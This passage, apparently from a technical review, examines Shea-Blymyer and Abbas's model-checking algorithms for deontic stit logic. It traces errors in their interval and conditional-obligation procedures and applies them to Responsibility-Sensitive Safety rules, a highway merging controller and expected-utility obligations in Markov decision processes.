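Adding one transition removes the obligation to keep away from the cyclist. Suppose a car behind the cyclist can also drop back to the start, with weight 6. The worst value of following falls to 1, because the car can drop back and squeeze past later. Its best value rises to 6, because the car can drop back and then pass on a clear road. The worst value of passing wide is also 1, because the car can meet oncoming traffic and then return to the start. The intervals are now [1, 6] for following, [1, 7] for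 passing wide and [1, 2] for squeezing past, and the algorithm discards none of the three actions.

This happens because ⊙ leaves the agent's own later choices open, not because the algorithm is faulty. The worst case of a careful action therefore includes careless actions afterwards. Controllers usually run in loops, which widen the intervals. Discounting reduces the effect because later weights count for less.

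### Finding the best and worst values

How the algorithm finds ℓ and u depends on λ. When λ is the minimum, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the fact that an endless run through finitely many states must eventually revisit a state. They list the simple cycles, which are loops that contain no smaller loop, and the paths that lead to them. u and ℓ are the highest and lowest values among the runs that follow one of these paths and then repeat its cycle forever.

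Their 2020 paper had a shorter rule, which took u to be the largest weight on any reachable transition. That rule fails on the cyclist automaton. A car that follows meets a weight of 6 on its first transition, but every such run in the original automaton is worth only 5.

Listing cycles is correct but can be very slow, since an automaton with ten states and a transition from each state to every other has 1,112,073 simple cycles. It is faster to compute the worst and best values from the transition weights. The worst value is the smallest weight on any reachable transition. The best value, u, is the highest threshold at which an endless run is still possible after deleting all transitions with weights below it.

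For the discounted sum, the program treats the automaton as a Markov decision process in which the agent picks the transition itself, not only the action. Value iteration, which repeatedly improves estimates of each state's value, then gives the best value. Running it again with all weights negated gives the worst value.

### What a check costs

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the complexity of Algorithm 1 as

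O(2σ(|T| + c_λ + |T| · 2^|φ|)).

Here σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| is the total number of states and transitions, c_λ is the amount of computation needed to find the extreme values, and |φ| is the length of the temporal formula in the content. The three terms in the brackets correspond to copying the automaton, computing the intervals and running the CTL* checker.

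The factor 2^|φ| grows fastest. With 1,000 states and transitions, the last term is about a million for a formula of length 10 and about a billion for one of length 20, while the copying term stays at 1,000. For a fixed formula, checking takes time proportional to the size of the automaton. That size can grow exponentially with the number of cars, because the automaton for several cars is the product of the automata for each. Five cars with 20 states each give 3.2 million combined states. If the program lists simple cycles to find the extreme values, c_λ can exceed both of the other terms.

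The computation required is still modest by the standards of stit logic. Shea-Blymyer notes in the 2021 survey that for some stit logics with several agents, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable. Model checking avoids that problem because it checks a formula against one given automaton, not all possible models.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the method in Python, using the model checker nuXmv to check the temporal formulas, and tried it on a controller for highway driving. Obligations whose content includes probabilities need a different kind of checker, since *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) expresses that content in PCTL.

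### Obligations under a condition

Evaluating a conditional obligation means comparing only the histories on which its condition B holds. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggested changing the algorithm slightly so that it accepts only optimal actions that guarantee both the obligation's content and B. This cannot work for the cottage fence, because the only optimal action is to build no fence, so the algorithm never considers the white fence.

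The 2021 version returns to the histories. It requires B to have a finite horizon τ, meaning that the first τ steps of any history determine whether B is true. For example, "the car reaches clear road within four steps" meets this requirement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use "the car never collides" in their highway study, although it fails the requirement because a history without a collision so far may still contain one later.

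For each first action, the program follows every path of τ steps on which B can hold. For each path, it builds an automaton that keeps to the path for τ steps and then behaves like the original. It computes the best and worst values of each automaton and combines them into one interval for the action. It then proceeds as in Algorithm 1.

The number of paths can reach σ^τ, and this factor appears in the stated cost:

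O(σ(|T| + σ^τ |T|² 2^|B| + σ^τ c_λ) + σ|T| 2^|φ|).

With three transitions out of every state, there are 59,049 paths of 10 steps and about 3.5 billion paths of 20 steps. Checking long horizons is therefore infeasible unless B rules out most paths early.

The published algorithm combines the intervals incorrectly. It takes the highest upper end, which is right, but it also takes the highest lower end. It should take the lowest lower end, because an action's worst value is the lowest value among all its histories that satisfy B.

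The original cyclist automaton shows the effect. Suppose the condition is that the car is not near the cyclist at the next step. Following has one path, with value 5, and passing wide has two, with values 7 and 3. The correct intervals are [5, 5] and [3, 7], so both actions remain. With the printed maximum, the interval for passing wide becomes [7, 7], and the algorithm discards following. It then wrongly reports that, under this condition, the car ought to ensure that it is not behind the cyclist at the next step, which would require pulling out, possibly into oncoming traffic.

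The subroutine that collects the paths also contains a small mistake. As printed, it returns as soon as it finds one suitable path, although its stated output is the set of all suitable paths.

Even without these errors, conditional obligations can be surprising. The condition B restricts how actions are compared, but an optimal action must still guarantee the obligation's content on all its histories, including those where B is false. In the original automaton, passing wide is the best action given that the car reaches clear road within two steps. But the car has no obligation under that condition to reach clear road within two steps, because passing wide might take it into oncoming traffic instead.

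### Intervals and dominance

Algorithm 1 compares whole intervals, whereas Horty's definition compares actions separately in each background state. Suppose a car can merge early or late, and the value depends on whether another car makes room at that moment:

| | Other car makes room | Other car does not |
|---|---|---|
| Merge early | 10 | 2 |
| Merge late | 9 | 1 |

Merging early is better in both columns, so it strictly dominates merging late, and the car ought to merge early. But the intervals are [2, 10] for merging early and [1, 9] for merging late. Because they overlap, the algorithm keeps both actions and finds no obligation to merge early.

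The mistake comes from the correctness proof in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 paper, where one action dominates another "by definition" exactly when its worst value is at least the other's best. This comparison leaves out the background states. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of summer-school slides on stit logic, presents it as a first attempt at ranking actions, before the state-by-state version.

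The proof is nearly right for an automaton with one agent, where there is a single background state. But Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say their method also covers several agents, using a product automaton.

The algorithm can miss unconditional obligations, but any it reports are genuine. It discards an action only when every outcome of that action is worse than every outcome of some other action. The discarded action is then worse in each background state, so the definition also excludes it. The algorithm therefore keeps every optimal action, but it may also keep some that are not optimal. Since an obligation's content must hold for every action that remains, keeping extra actions can only reduce the number of obligations reported.

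The algorithm can also report false permissions. A permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so each obligation the algorithm misses can produce a false permission. In the example, the algorithm reports that the car may merge late, although DAU does not permit this. A designer can therefore trust the obligations it reports more than the permissions.

Conditions complicate this further. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and the condition is that exactly one of them goes. The outcome is worth 10 if the first car goes and 8 if the other does. Under this condition, the other car waits when the first goes and goes when the first waits, so there is no background state in which to compare the first car's two actions, and the definition counts both as optimal. The interval test compares 10 with 8 and discards waiting. It therefore produces an obligation for the first car to go,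 which the definition does not support, even with the lower end corrected to a minimum.

The unconditional test is easy to repair if the automaton records what the other agents do. Each transition out of the initial state would be labeled with their choices as well as the agent's own. The program could then compute an interval for each pair of an action and a background state, and compare actions one background state at a time. Every pair uses at least one transition, so there are at most σ intervals. This adds little computation, and the program would find the obligation to merge early.

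### Ties

The interval test also departs from the definition when the top of one interval equals the bottom of another, even with a single agent. Suppose one action has the interval [1, 5] and another has [5, 8]. The second strictly dominates the first, so the first is not optimal. But Algorithm 1 discards the first only if the second's lower end is greater than 5, so it keeps the first and may again miss an obligation.

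Such ties are common when λ is the minimum. For example, if squeezing past always leaves exactly 2 seconds in the cyclist automaton with the option of dropping back, its interval is [2, 2]. Following has the interval [2, 6] and passing wide has [2, 7]. Both have a minimum of 2 because either can lead back to the start and to a later squeeze. By the definition, both strictly dominate squeezing past, so the car ought not to be near the cyclist at the next step. The algorithm keeps all three actions, so it misses this obligation.

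Replacing "greater than" with "at least" in the test would cause a worse problem. Two actions that both have the interval [5, 5] would eliminate each other. If they were the only actions, none would be left to test, and the algorithm would return "yes" for every obligation, including one to bring about a contradiction. The correct rule for a single agent is to discard an action if another's lower end is at least its upper end, unless both intervals are the same single number.

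Value iteration makes ties harder to handle because it normally stops at an approximation. If two actions are equally good, a small numerical error can put one slightly above the other. The program then discards an optimal action and may report an obligation that doesn't exist. To prevent this, it needs error bounds on the computed values and should discard an action only when the gap between the two actions' intervals is larger than the possible error.

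## What did checking reveal about rules for self-driving cars?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried DAU on two existing designs for self-driving cars: a set of safety rules from industry and a highway controller. They turned the rules into formulas by hand and worked out what followed from them. They used their model checker on the controller.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of self-driving technology. No car can avoid every accident, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident. It is a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to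 take reasonable care when they might harm others. Five rules summarize it:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Never cut recklessly into another lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Exact definitions lie behind these rules. For rule 1, the smallest safe distance between two cars driving in the same direction is

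d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while it responds and then brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 79 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, it would be about 135 metres. A higher B makes the rule safer but slows traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

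They proved that if every car responds to danger as RSS prescribes, no cars collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for motion along the lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical movement.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the equations of motion. Their formulas concern a planner that makes decisions such as "change lanes" and leaves the steering to other software. They skipped rules 4 and 5 as too vague, which is true only of the one-line versions. The full definition of rule 5, for example, requires a car endangered by another driver's mistake to look for a maneuver that avoids a collision if that driver continues as before. The maneuver must also respect the car's duties towards everyone else.

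They added a sixth rule, that a car need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. The rule comes from a passage in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject driving so cautious that it blocks traffic.

In August 2026, Mobileye's website still presented the original five rules, on a page titled *responsibility sensitive safety* (RSS). The page lists a Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. The company plans to run its own robotaxis in a US city from 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

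### Avoiding a collision or refraining from one

Let φ mean that car α collides with the car ahead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered two formulas for rule 1:

- Avoiding: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ], which means that α ought to ensure that it does not hit the car ahead.
- Refraining: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]], which means that α ought to ensure that it does not deliberately hit the car ahead.

The two formulas differ in truth value when a collision becomes inevitable. The avoiding formula is then false, because in DAU an agent never has an obligation it can't meet. The refraining formula is trivially true, because nobody can deliberately bring about the inevitable. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas preferred the refraining formula because they wanted an obligation that disappears once it is impossible to meet. They recognized a year later that the avoiding formula already behaves this way.

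The formulas also differ when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a car is closing fast on a stationary queue. If it brakes now, it will certainly stop in time. If it keeps its speed, it will crash unless the queue moves off. A car that keeps its speed still counts as refraining from a crash, because the crash isn't guaranteed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend the refraining formula for long horizons, over which no action can guarantee safety. The avoiding formula is too demanding there, but the refraining formula rules out only actions that make a crash certain, and even very reckless driving seldom does that.

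For rule 2, they wrote

⊙[α cstit: □(ψ ∨ ψ_r ⟹ ¬ψ_r)],

where ψ is a non-reckless cut-in and ψ_r a reckless one. The part in parentheses is equivalent to ¬ψ_r, so the formula means only that the car ought never to cut in recklessly. The hard part is defining "reckless", which RSS does with distances and speeds and the formula leaves open.

The 2020 version had ∀ in front of □. At a given moment, ∀ covers the histories in every action available to the car, including actions it doesn't take. The car would therefore have had this obligation only if reckless cut-ins were already impossible whatever it did. The 2021 version drops the ∀.

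### Right of way

In the first attempt at rule 3, a car takes the right of way if it drives through the area of conflict when not every other car gives way to it. Each car α ought to ensure that it doesn't do this, which means ensuring that "α does not drive through, or everyone gives way to α".

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rejected this formula because of a theorem. If α ought to ensure "A or B", and A is false on every history, then α ought to ensure B. This holds because every optimal action guarantees "A or B", and without A only B is left. If α is sliding on a wet road and can't avoid driving through, it then seems to have an obligation to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable.

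The theorem is correct, but the unreasonable obligation follows only if the sliding car has the original obligation. It has that obligation only if its optimal actions guarantee that everyone gives way. If even one other driver can refuse, independence of agents implies that no action of the sliding car can guarantee this. The car then doesn't have the original obligation, so the theorem doesn't apply and the car has no obligation to make others yield.

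The replacement formula is

⊙[α cstit: □(¬g ⟹ ¬p)],

where p means that α proceeds and g means that others have granted it the right of way. This doesn't avoid the problem they saw in the first attempt. "If not g, then not p" is equivalent to "not p, or g", so the same theorem applies. If a car that can't help proceeding has this obligation, it ought to ensure that others grant it the right of way.

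The formula also doesn't quite match what RSS means by "given, not taken". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that has a green light while another car, whose light is red, is stuck in the junction. The first car has priority, but it must still brake if it has enough distance. If g means having priority, the formula allows the car to drive into the junction. If g means that the other drivers have given way, the formula correctly requires the car to stop. But it would also make a car on a main road wait for consent at every side street, whereas RSS lets that car drive normally.

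Drivers can obey a ban on taking the right of way by all stopping forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added an obligation for the drivers as a group to ensure that one of them has the right of way, without specifying which one. At a four-way junction, no driver can ensure this alone if the others can refuse to yield, but all four can ensure it together.

As printed, the group formula lacks a temporal operator. In the 2021 paper, the truth of a basic statement such as g at a given moment does not depend on which history follows. The group therefore has the obligation only if some driver already has the right of way. Adding the operator X ("at the next step") would make the obligation depend on what the drivers do.

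### Assertive driving as a permission

The 2020 paper interpreted the sixth rule as an obligation. A car that wants to change lanes ought to refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way. The 2021 paper turned this into a permission:

P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: g R ¬p]]/w),

where w means that α wants to change lanes. R is the temporal operator "release", and g R ¬p means roughly that α doesn't proceed until it has the right of way. The permission fits RSS better, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the overcautious reading of the duty of care as valid but not useful. A timid car is a nuisance, but it breaks no rule.

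However, the permission conflicts with the formula for rule 3. If a car ought never to proceed without the right of way, all its optimal actions guarantee that it waits for the right of way. The permission requires an optimal action that doesn't deliberately guarantee waiting. The car can have both the obligation and the permission only if waiting is inevitable, or through a technicality in the definition of R. The formula g R ¬p requires the car to stay put even at the step when it receives the right of way, so a car that sets off at that step doesn't count as waiting.

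The 2020 paper included a proposition about when a car has both rule 3 and the sixth rule as obligations. One condition is that every optimal action contains a history on which the car proceeds without the right of way. But then no optimal action guarantees obedience to rule 3, so the car doesn't have that obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reasoned that the car would avoid that history by choosing well later, but ⊙ leaves later choices open. The proposition does not appear in the 2021 paper.

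RSS avoids the conflict by using distances. A car without priority may merge in front of another if the other car can still stop in time. The formulas cannot express this because they represent only whether a car proceeds and whether it has the right of way.

### Does RSS allow a car to facilitate accidents?

A car that follows RSS works out its proper response to each other car separately, then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shaped calculation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take it to mean that the car can disregard accidents between two other cars. They object that a driver can be at fault for facilitating such an accident. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car hits that second car.

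Their formal argument takes φ to be an accident between two other cars that α can facilitate. They read [α dstit: φ] as "α facilitates the accident". To refrain from facilitating it is [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]], and to refrain from refraining adds another layer of the same kind. A theorem from Horty's book states that refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing:

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] ≡ [α dstit: φ].

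To see why, suppose that some of α's actions guarantee the accident and others don't. α refrains from causing the accident by taking an action that doesn't guarantee it. To refrain from refraining, α must take an action that does, which is the same as deliberately causing the accident. If no action guarantees the accident, or all of them do, both sides of the equivalence are false.

According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows a car to refrain from refraining. The theorem then implies that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others.

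The theorem holds but adds little to the argument. Its two sides are equivalent, so the premise that RSS allows refraining from refraining is the conclusion in other words. The evidence for the premise is also weak. It consists of two remarks in the RSS paper about why pairwise calculation is fast and free of contradictions, and neither is about whether a car may contribute to an accident between others.

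The formula also fails to describe the braking example. Suppose α is in front, β is behind it, and a third car is behind β:

| | β leaves room | β follows closely |
|---|---|---|
| α brakes repeatedly | no accident | the third car hits β |
| α drives steadily | no accident | no accident |

In the everyday sense, α facilitates the accident in the top right cell. But [α dstit: φ] is false there, because braking repeatedly doesn't guarantee an accident. Agents' choices are independent, so if β can prevent the accident by leaving room, some history combines α's braking with β's leaving room, and nobody crashes in it. The formula can be true only if the other drivers can't prevent the accident, in which case α has caused it rather than just facilitated it.

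DAU could express a weaker idea, that α leaves the accident possible although α could have ruled it out. This fits the table, but it would seldom apply in traffic because a car can rarely rule out an accident between two other cars. A definition closer to ordinary usage would compare the probability of an accident after repeated braking with the probability after steady driving, but DAU can't make that comparison because it has no probabilities.

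The worry about RSS is still partly justified. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that fails to keep a safe distance from a stopped vehicle and swerves around it at the last moment. The car behind sees the stopped vehicle too late and hits it. They find it unclear whether the car that swerved is to blame, since it took no part in the collision. That car broke the RSS rules, but a driver who brakes repeatedly within the permitted limits breaks none of them. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* promises that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. This is plausible only if starting a chain of braking doesn't count as causing the accident that follows.

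### The highway controller

Alain Girault's controller, published in 2004, lets a car merge onto an automated highway and leave at an exit. Girault showed that if every car uses it, no cars collide, and each one completes its maneuver or safely abandons it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adapted the controller into a stit automaton with states such as start, passEntry, onHighway and reachExit. A car that abandons the merge goes to doNotEnter. A collision is possible from every other state on the road, because a car without the controller might drive recklessly.

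This was a test on a small hand-built model. It involved no road data, no perception system and no production controller.

They first checked three missions in CTL*, and the automaton satisfied all of them:

- The car can eventually get onto the highway.
- The car can reach the exit within four steps.
- The car can avoid colliding forever.

Each mission requires only one suitable path. A controller that crashed on every other path would also pass, so these results provide little assurance.

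The checks of obligations were more informative. Outside doNotEnter, the car has no obligation to ensure that it never collides, or even that it avoids a collision at the next step. In both cases, another car might move recklessly after any action the car takes, so no action guarantees safety.

The diagram's caption lists "collide" among the car's own actions, which doesn't fit this explanation. If colliding were a separate choice, any other action would guarantee that the car doesn't collide at the next step. The explanation requires a collision to be a possible outcome of every action. Two actions from the same state can't lead to the same next state, so the automaton would then need a separate collision state for each action.

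Suppose an immediate crash is the worst possible outcome, and equally bad whichever action precedes it. Since every action might end in a crash, an action that can also turn out better is never strictly dominated. If all the car's actions can turn out better, all of them are optimal. The car then ought to ensure only what is inevitable, and it has permission for anything that is possible.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagined that the car was an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. They checked whether it was permitted to reach the exit within four steps, and found that it was. They found that the same permission holds for any number of steps within which the exit is reachable.

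### "Never collide, given no collision"

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also checked the conditional obligation that, given that no collision ever occurs, the car ought to ensure that no collision ever occurs. This obligation did not hold outside doNotEnter, even though it sounds almost like a tautology.

The condition changes only the ranking of actions. The best action must still guarantee safety on all its histories, but some of those histories contain a collision, so the obligation fails. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group, since α can't do it without the other driver.

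This condition also violates the algorithm's finite-horizon requirement. If the program checks only the first τ steps, it keeps every path that could still remain safe. It then computes each path's value from all its continuations, including those that later end in a crash, so the ranking is not the one the definition requires.

The answer is still correct here. No action guarantees safety, so the obligation fails whichever actions rank best. The error could matter for other obligations. For this particular condition, an exact method is to delete the collision states and any dead ends this creates, then compute the best and worst values in what remains, since the remaining runs are exactly those without a collision.

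### Changing the weights

The last checks concerned assertive driving at passEntry. The car had the permission from the sixth rule, but only because every path from passEntry satisfies g R ¬p. The car can't avoid waiting for the right of way there, so its waiting can't be deliberate, and it therefore has permission not to wait deliberately.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested a more aggressive permission,

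P[α cstit: [α dstit: ¬(g R ¬p)]],

which means that the car may deliberately ensure that it does not wait for the right of way. This failed because no action guarantees it.

They then modified the automaton so that the car can choose a "civil" merge, after which it always yields, or an "uncivil" one, after which it may refuse to yield. The other driver, β, usually avoids a collision, and a crash happens only if the car doesn't yield and β drives with determined aggression. The three missions still hold. The car still has no obligation at the start to ensure that it never collides, but it trivially has one in the many states from which it can no longer reach a collision.

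At passEntry, the results now depend on the weights:

| At passEntry | Original automaton | Modified, yielding is the only optimal action | Modified, not yielding is also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to avoid a collision at the next step | no | yes | no |
| Permission not to wait deliberately | yes, trivially | no | yes |
| Permission to deliberately ensure not waiting | no | no | yes |

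No choice of weights can give the modified car both the aggressive permission and the obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. The permission holds only if not yielding is optimal, and not yielding might lead to a crash. An obligation must hold for every optimal action, so the car loses the obligation to avoid a collision.

The ambulance is at a disadvantage when the weights favor civil driving. If cruising civilly is the only optimal action on the highway, the car must spend at least one more step there before it can exit. If the deadline leaves no time for that step, the car loses its permission to leave early. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position, because defensive driving removes a permission that an emergency may require.

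The obligation to avoid a collision also requires odd weights. Suppose yielding is worth 5, getting through safely without yielding is worth 6, and a crash is worth −1,000. Yielding doesn't dominate, because not yielding might bring 6. Both actions are optimal, so the car has no obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. Making the crash a thousand times worse doesn't change this. To create the obligation, the designer has to make yielding worth at least as much as getting through safely without yielding, regardless of the crash's probability or severity.

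## What changes when actions are ranked by expected utility?

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ranking actions this way changes the result for the merging car. Yielding is worth 5, getting through without yielding is worth 6, and a crash is worth −1,000. Under dominance, the car has no obligation to yield, however likely or severe the crash. If not yielding leads to a crash with probability p, its expected utility is 6 − 1,006p. This is less than 5 when p is above 1/1,006 (about 0.1%), so the car then ought to yield. If a crash is worth −10,000, the threshold falls to 1/10,006.

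The new ranking can also require an agent to take risks. Under dominance, the car was free to yield or not, but now it ought not to yield if p is below the threshold, because not yielding is then the better action.

### Quality in place of dominance

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced expected act utilitarianism (EAU) in 2022. EAU keeps DAU's moments, histories, actions and cstit operator, but expresses the content of obligations in PCTL instead of CTL*. For example, ⊗[α cstit: P≥0.1(□¬speed)] means that a nurse robot ought to ensure at least a 0.1 probability that it never speeds.

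Every action K available at a moment m has a quality, Q(K). If the agent has no further choices after K, Q(K) is the expected value of the histories in K. Otherwise,

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × max Q(K′),

where the sum covers the moments m′ that can come directly after K, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available at m′. Because of the maximum, the ranking assumes that the agent will choose well later. An action is optimal if no other available action has a higher quality. The ought then has the same form as before:

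⊗[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example and algorithm fix the agent's action before evaluating a probability bound. Otherwise, because PCTL evaluates a bound in a state, the bound would seem to have the same truth value on every history through m, and either every action would guarantee it or none would. The agent's later choices stay open, so a lower bound must hold whatever the agent does next.

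### A tree with five histories

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a small tree. At moment m, an agent can take K1 or K2. K1 always leads to a second moment, m′, where the agent can take K3 or K4. K2 leads to one of two histories by chance.

| History | How it comes about | Value | What is true on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K1, then K3 | 7 | A |
| h2 | K1, then K4, with probability 0.7 | 8 | B and H |
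| h3 | K1, then K4, with probability 0.3 | 4 | B and T |
| h4 | K2, with probability 0.5 | 10 | B and H |
| h5 | K2, with probability 0.5 | 5 | B and T |

The calculation starts at the later moment, m′, where K3 has quality 7.0 and K4 has quality 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. K1 is certain to lead to m′, so its quality is the larger of these, 7.0. K2 has quality 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. K2 is therefore the only optimal action at m, and since B is true on both of its histories, the agent ought to ensure B. The agent has no obligation to ensure H, which fails on h5, but it ought to ensure that H has a probability of at least 0.5.

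An agent that takes K1 anyway violates the obligation to ensure B. At m′ its best action is K3, so it now ought to ensure A. B is false on the only history in K3.

Dominance gives a different result on the same tree. The values are {7, 8, 4} for K1 and {10, 5} for K2. K2's worst value, 5, is below K1's best, 8, and K1's worst value, 4, is below K2's best, 10. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. K1 contains h1, on which B is false, so the obligation to ensure B no longer holds. The only remaining obligation is the empty one to ensure "A or B".

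EAU ranks actions on the assumption that the agent will choose well later, but it derives obligations from all the histories an action allows, including those where the agent chooses badly. Suppose K4 led to h2 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. K4 would then have quality 7.6, and so would K1, which would become the only optimal action at m. An agent that continued to choose well would take K4 and bring about B. But K1 also contains h1, where the agent chooses badly at m′, so K1 doesn't guarantee B and the agent has no obligation at m to ensure it. Obligations that concern a whole policy remove this inconsistency.

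The assumption of good later choices can also remove an obligation that DAU supports. Suppose a van can either cross a bridge now, which is worth 10, or wait. If it waits, it can then cross, which is also worth 10, or stay behind for good, which is worth 5. Crossing now strictly dominates waiting, so under DAU the van ought to cross now. Under EAU, waiting also has quality 10, because the van can still cross at the next step. Both actions are optimal, so the van has no obligation to cross now. EAU never ranks a dominated action above the action that dominates it, but the two can tie.

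### When an agent ought to gamble

In Horty's gambling problem, an agent can keep 5 dollars or bet them for a chance to end up with 10, and DAU produces no obligation to do either. If the agent wins with probability p, betting has quality 10p and keeping the money has quality 5. Under EAU, the agent therefore ought to bet if p is above 0.5 and keep the money if p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both actions are optimal and the agent has only the empty obligation.

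Even at p = 0.9 the agent has no obligation to win, since no available action guarantees a win. It ought to ensure at least a 0.9 probability of winning, and it meets this obligation by placing the bet, even if the bet then loses.

Ranking actions by expected utility answers McNamara's objection about the appointment, in which arriving safely is worth 10, staying at home 0 and dying on the way −100. If the probability of a fatal crash is p, driving has quality 10 − 110p, which is higher than the 0 for staying at home when p is below 1/11. With a more realistic p of 0.0001, the person ought to drive, and ought to ensure that the probability of arriving safely is at least 0.9999.

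Under EAU, the sizes of the values matter, not just their order as under dominance. In the appointment example, replacing −100 with −1,000,000 lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 100,000, so whoever chooses the values decides how much risk is acceptable to keep a promise.

### From a Markov decision process to a tree

A Markov decision process (MDP) supplies the values and the probabilities. It unrolls into a tree as a stit automaton does, except that each step to a new moment also has the probability given by the MDP. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

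For the car behind a truck, waiting leads to a single new moment, at which the car is still behind the truck. Trying to pass leads to a moment on clear road with probability 0.8 and to another moment behind the truck with probability 0.2. At either moment behind the truck, the car can again wait or try to pass.

"Try to pass" is a single action in the MDP but a different set of histories at each moment where it is available. Makarova and Abbas therefore suggest adding action types, labels that record which of these sets correspond to the same MDP action.

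The optimal actions in the tree are the Bellman-optimal actions of the MDP. Let V*(s) be the highest expected discounted reward that the agent can obtain from state s onwards. Reinforcement learning ranks the actions K in s by q(K), the expected value of V* in the next state. The quality Q(K) in the tree also includes the rewards collected up to and including s, and it discounts later rewards for the steps already taken. As with stit automata, neither difference changes the order of the actions.

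In the truck example, trying to pass has a higher expected utility than waiting, both at the start (18.78 versus 17.90) and after a failed first attempt (17.90 versus 17.11).

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive the correspondence by rewriting their definition of quality with rewards and a discount factor inside the recursion. The two versions give the same optimal actions but different numbers, because the original evaluates whole histories from the root and the rewritten one evaluates only the future. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas nevertheless present them as the same quantity.

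### Adding up infinitely many histories

The recursion needs a base case, but the tree of an MDP has no last moment, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stop at moments after which the agent's choices no longer affect utility. At such a moment m, they define the quality of K as the sum of Value(h) × Pr(h|m) over the histories h in K. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

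This sum works for a car that always tries to pass the truck. Nothing random happens once the car is on clear road, so single histories have positive probabilities. The history on which the car succeeds at attempt n has probability 0.8 × 0.2^(n−1) and value 10 + 10 × 0.9^n. Multiplying each history's probability by its value and adding the products gives 18.78, which matches the earlier calculation.

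Multiplying each history's value by its probability fails to rank actions when the randomness never ends. Suppose a fair coin is flipped at every step and has no effect on the rewards. Any particular sequence of n results has probability 1/2^n, so an infinite history has probability zero. Every product of value and probability is then zero, and so is the quality of every action. An action that earns 2 at every step therefore ties with one that earns 1, and the agent has no obligation to prefer the first.

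The sum can also count the same value twice. Suppose an agent can take 8 now or go to a second moment and press one of two buttons, each worth 5. Since the buttons are equally good, the rule allows the sum. Each button's history has probability 1 once the agent has chosen it, so the sum for going to the second moment is 5 + 5 = 10. The agent then "ought" to give up 8 to get 5. Taking the maximum over the two buttons gives the right quality, 5.

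*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the 2024 follow-up, omits the sum and gives only the recursion. In an infinite tree, the recursion alone does not determine the actions' qualities, because it contains no rewards. Assigning quality 5 to every action satisfies it, as does assigning quality 6.

The Bellman equation repairs the definition by adding the reward R at each step and discounting the rest by the factor γ:

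q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) × (R(m′) + γ × max q(K′)).

For a finite MDP, this equation has exactly one solution. If two solutions differed by at most d anywhere, substituting both into the right-hand side would show that they differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, repeating this step shrinks the possible difference to zero.

Another repair assigns probabilities to sets of histories. The histories that share a given beginning form a cylinder set, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that beginning. In the coin example, the set of histories that begin with two heads has probability 1/4, although each history in it has probability zero. These probabilities extend to more complicated sets, so the expected value of an infinite future can be defined as an integral. The agent's later choices must be fixed first, so the quality of K is the highest expected value of any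 policy that begins with K.

Makarova and Abbas describe cylinder sets in an appendix, but their definition of quality still sums over single histories. This doesn't affect the 2022 program, which finds the optimal actions by value iteration, using the Bellman equation.

### Which laws hold

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove several laws for ⊗. If two statements are equivalent, an agent ought to ensure one exactly when it ought to ensure the other. An agent ought to ensure "A and B" exactly when it ought to ensure A and ought to ensure B. Every tautology is obligatory. These properties make ⊗ a "normal" operator, like the necessity operator of standard modal logic. They also prove that no agent ought to ensure both A and "not A", and that if one agent ought to ensure A, no other agent ought to ensure "not A".

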